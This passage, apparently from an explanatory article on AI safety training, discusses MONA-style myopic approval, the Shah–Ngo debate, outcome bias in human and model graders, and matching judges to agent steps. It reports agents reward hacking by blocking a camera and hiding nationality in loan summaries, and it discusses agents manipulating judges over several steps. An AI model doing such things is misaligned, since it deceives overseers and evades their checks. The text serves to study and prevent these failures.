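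Letting the agent plan several steps ahead before approval takes over helps only if it can plan far enough. If the judge scores by distance, the agent in the corridor would have to plan all nine steps, just as a judge comparing clips had to see all nine. A horizon that long also gives the agent time to cheat. In Camera Dropbox, longer horizons made the agent better at the task when approval was inaccurate, but also made it more likely to block the camera.

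Heath's main experiment replaced the perfect approval with simple models trained to predict intended behavior and cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath cautions that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. The runs also lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings were tried only once. The result shows that preventing a cheat is no evidence that the judge can guide the agent through a task, though it doesn't show that learned approval must fail.

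One might try to help the judge by letting it see more of what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues discuss six ways to produce approval. The table lists them roughly from safest to least safe and shows how each applies to the corridor.

| How the judge decides on approval | The trip to the key earns approval if | Room for cheating over several steps |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | They know about the lock and the key | Very little |
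| Predicts how useful the action will be to the agent | They see why the agent needs the key | Little |
| Asks a better predictor, such as a research team | The team sees why | The team may predict success without mentioning that it depends on a cheat |
| Takes over, finishes the task and uses the result | They find the key after taking over | The agent may steer them into completing a cheat |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | The agent finds the key and the simulator includes the lock | Any cheat that works in the simulator |
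| Uses the result of the real episode | The agent succeeds | As much as in ordinary training |

The researchers tested something close to the fourth method on the loan task. They gave the summary to a frozen copy of a model instead of asking a judge about it, let that model decide on the loan, and used the result as approval. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, although it was itself trained to look only one step ahead.

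This conflicts with the rollout methods described earlier. Running the episode to the end many times can reveal a use for a key that no judge foresaw, but it can also reward cheating that no judge noticed. A designer has to choose based on which error is more likely and which would do more harm.

MONA also rules out some good moves that a judge wouldn't expect. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol, now known as Move 37, that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. A judge scoring each move as it was played would probably have discouraged it. Rewarding this foresight was safe because the rules of Go define winning exactly. Farquhar and colleagues recommended better monitoring instead of MONA for the systems of 2025. They meant MONA for future agents whose cheating people might be unable to detect.

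### The dispute over myopic training

Researchers had argued about this trade-off for years before MONA. In 2018, Leike and colleagues noted that agents trained only on immediate feedback have less incentive to carry out harmful long-term plans, but also less incentive to accept a short-term loss for a later benefit, as a necessary setback requires. The user has to handle credit assignment, working out which actions lead to good results later, and is also responsible for avoiding long-term harm. Leike and colleagues thought this training might still be enough where people can easily see which actions help. For instance, a user could teach a simulated robot to do a backflip without being able to do one.

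In 2020, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo made a broader case against myopic training, arguing that predicting the effects of an action is much harder than recognizing a good result. If a trainer can't tell whether an email was a good idea, they can ordinarily wait for the reply before rewarding the agent, but with a myopic agent they have to decide when it sends the email. Training AlphaGo this way would have required someone who already understood the advantages of each of its moves.

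Ngo also argued that short-sighted training needn't produce a short-sighted agent. If $M(s,a)$ is any approval function, an ordinary far-sighted learner would end up with the same preferences between actions if its reward were

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

In the corridor, if approval equals the optimal value of each action, the first step left gets 0.430 − 0.9 × 0.478 = 0, which is its original reward. An agent that planned all the way to the goal would do well under either kind of training, so either kind could encourage planning.

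Rohin Shah, later senior author on the MONA paper, accepted that myopic training doesn't ensure myopic thinking. His main defense was that small errors in approval are less dangerous than small errors in reward. A boat-racing program had learned to circle for points instead of finishing the race. Shah argued that a person approving each action would not have approved of the circling, even if that person would have written the same flawed reward function. He also pointed out that either the judge or the agent has to predict effects many years ahead, and that the judge is the safer choice while nobody can yet trust the agent's aims.

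Shah and Ngo disagreed most about manipulation. Shah suggested that the judge could watch the whole episode and then approve or disapprove of each action. Ngo replied that if the agent's early actions misled the judge about the result, the judge would approve of all of them, just as ordinary training would reward them. Shah agreed that a judge worried about manipulation over a certain number of actions shouldn't wait that many actions before giving feedback.

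Ngo thought that prediction alone wouldn't solve this either. He imagined an agent writing a novel one paragraph at a time, with propaganda planned for later chapters. The judge would have to predict the rest of the novel to evaluate the first paragraph, and a detailed enough prediction would contain the propaganda. A vaguer prediction might be safe, but it wouldn't be enough for tasks such as building a rocket, where the judge has to know months ahead which bolts will fit.

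The main question is whether a judge can recognize a good action without working out its consequences in detail. Shah thought people often do this by habit and rules of thumb, and that tools could make the judge more capable than the agent. He conceded that a judge less capable than the agent would probably have to judge actions by their consequences.

The later experiments support part of each position. The programming agent behaved well under MONA even though its judge ignored test coverage, as Shah would expect. The loan agent resumed cheating once approval was based on outcomes, which supports Ngo's warning about judging after the fact. Heath's weak result fits Ngo's concern that good approval is hard to provide, although the tiny training budget could also explain it. These experiments don't settle the main disagreement, because none of them tested an agent that was better than its judge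 at planning.

### When success excuses bad steps

Knowing the result can bias even an honest judge, which is another reason to withhold it, besides manipulation. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), students read about medical decisions and gambles and how each had turned out. They knew they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. Yet across five studies, when the outcome was good, they rated the thinking as better, the decision-maker as more competent, or themselves as more willing to let that person decide for them.

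The first of these experiments had only 20 participants. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated it online with 692 people and again found that good outcomes raised the ratings. Each person in the new study saw only one version of a decision, so nobody could keep their ratings consistent by remembering an earlier one.

Language models make a similar mistake with written reasoning. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, gave nine models mathematics solutions that reached the right answer but contained an obvious flaw. Some solutions left out an essential step, put the steps in the wrong order or argued in a circle. Others used a fact that the problem didn't give. The models had to give full marks only to flawless solutions.

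| Grader | Solved the problems | Caught flaws behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | At least 94.7% | 51.6% |
| Claude Fable 5, the best model | At least 94.7% | 83.4% |
| People | 80.8% | 74.5% |

The 195 people had easier problems on average than the models did, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, and the contrast within each row is more informative. People graded almost as well as they solved, while the models graded much worse than they solved. The models caught at least 97.4% of the flawed solutions that also had a wrong answer. They had the most trouble noticing a missing step, and people were also close to guessing there.

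In one example, a student's circular solution to a problem about toy cars and trucks cited invented principles and asserted the answer. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited the student with an equation the student never wrote. A judge that did this with an agent's episode would itself supply the justification for a bad step.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the right answer caused the leniency. In four open-weight models, they replaced the internal signals produced by a right answer with those produced by a wrong one, and many of the verdicts changed. Process reward models made similar errors, even though they are designed to judge steps. These findings all concern mathematics, where a reader can often fill in a missing step without harm. A missing eligibility check is more serious, but Mohammadi's judge could compare the steps with a written procedure, which probably made the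 omission easier to see.

Bad luck can also mislead a model. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) set up 256 simulated office tasks, each with a reliable tool and a less reliable one. In some runs, the agent chose the reliable tool and it failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model, given the lesson and the full record of both tools, chose a tool for the next run. It chose the less reliable tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson.

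Asking the writer to consider whether the decision was sound given what the agent knew beforehand reduced the rate to 7.5%. A neutral instruction that also allowed the writer to conclude that nothing needed to change reduced it to 3.1%. The results varied greatly among the 11 models, and the effect was much smaller when the record stated that failures were independent. Lessons from lucky successes with the worse tool showed almost no such effect. This experiment tested lessons, not scores, but it suggests that a judge might start scoring a sensible detour poorly after a single unlucky failure.

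A designer can test a judge for this bias by showing it the same steps with different endings. The endings should differ only because of chance, such as a server failing after the agent has fetched a file correctly. If the score for fetching the file changes with the ending, the judge is letting luck affect its score.

### Matching the judge to the step

Different steps in one episode can go to different judges.

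| Kind of step | Suitable judge |
|---|---|
| Its use is visible at once, such as walking to the door with the key | A short view of that step |
| A harmless setback whose purpose the judge knows | A live judge that approves it immediately and later checks the promised result |
| A harmless step whose purpose nobody can foresee | A judge that leaves the verdict open and asks about the step's contribution once the episode ends |
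| A risky choice that depends on chance | A judge that considers only what the agent knew, or an average over many attempts |
| A harmful or irreversible step | A live check that can stop the agent, however good its explanation sounds |
| A step that could influence later scores, such as writing the tests for its own code | Immediate approval, with no credit for later rewards |

A step can belong in more than one row. Buying the pickaxe is a necessary setback, and it is also irreversible because the agent can't get its 30 coins back. A judge that knows the price, the deadline and the rate of digging can confirm before the purchase that the agent will still reach 100 coins in time. If the judge doesn't know the rate, the agent could first dig for an hour with a borrowed pickaxe, or ask a person to approve the purchase.
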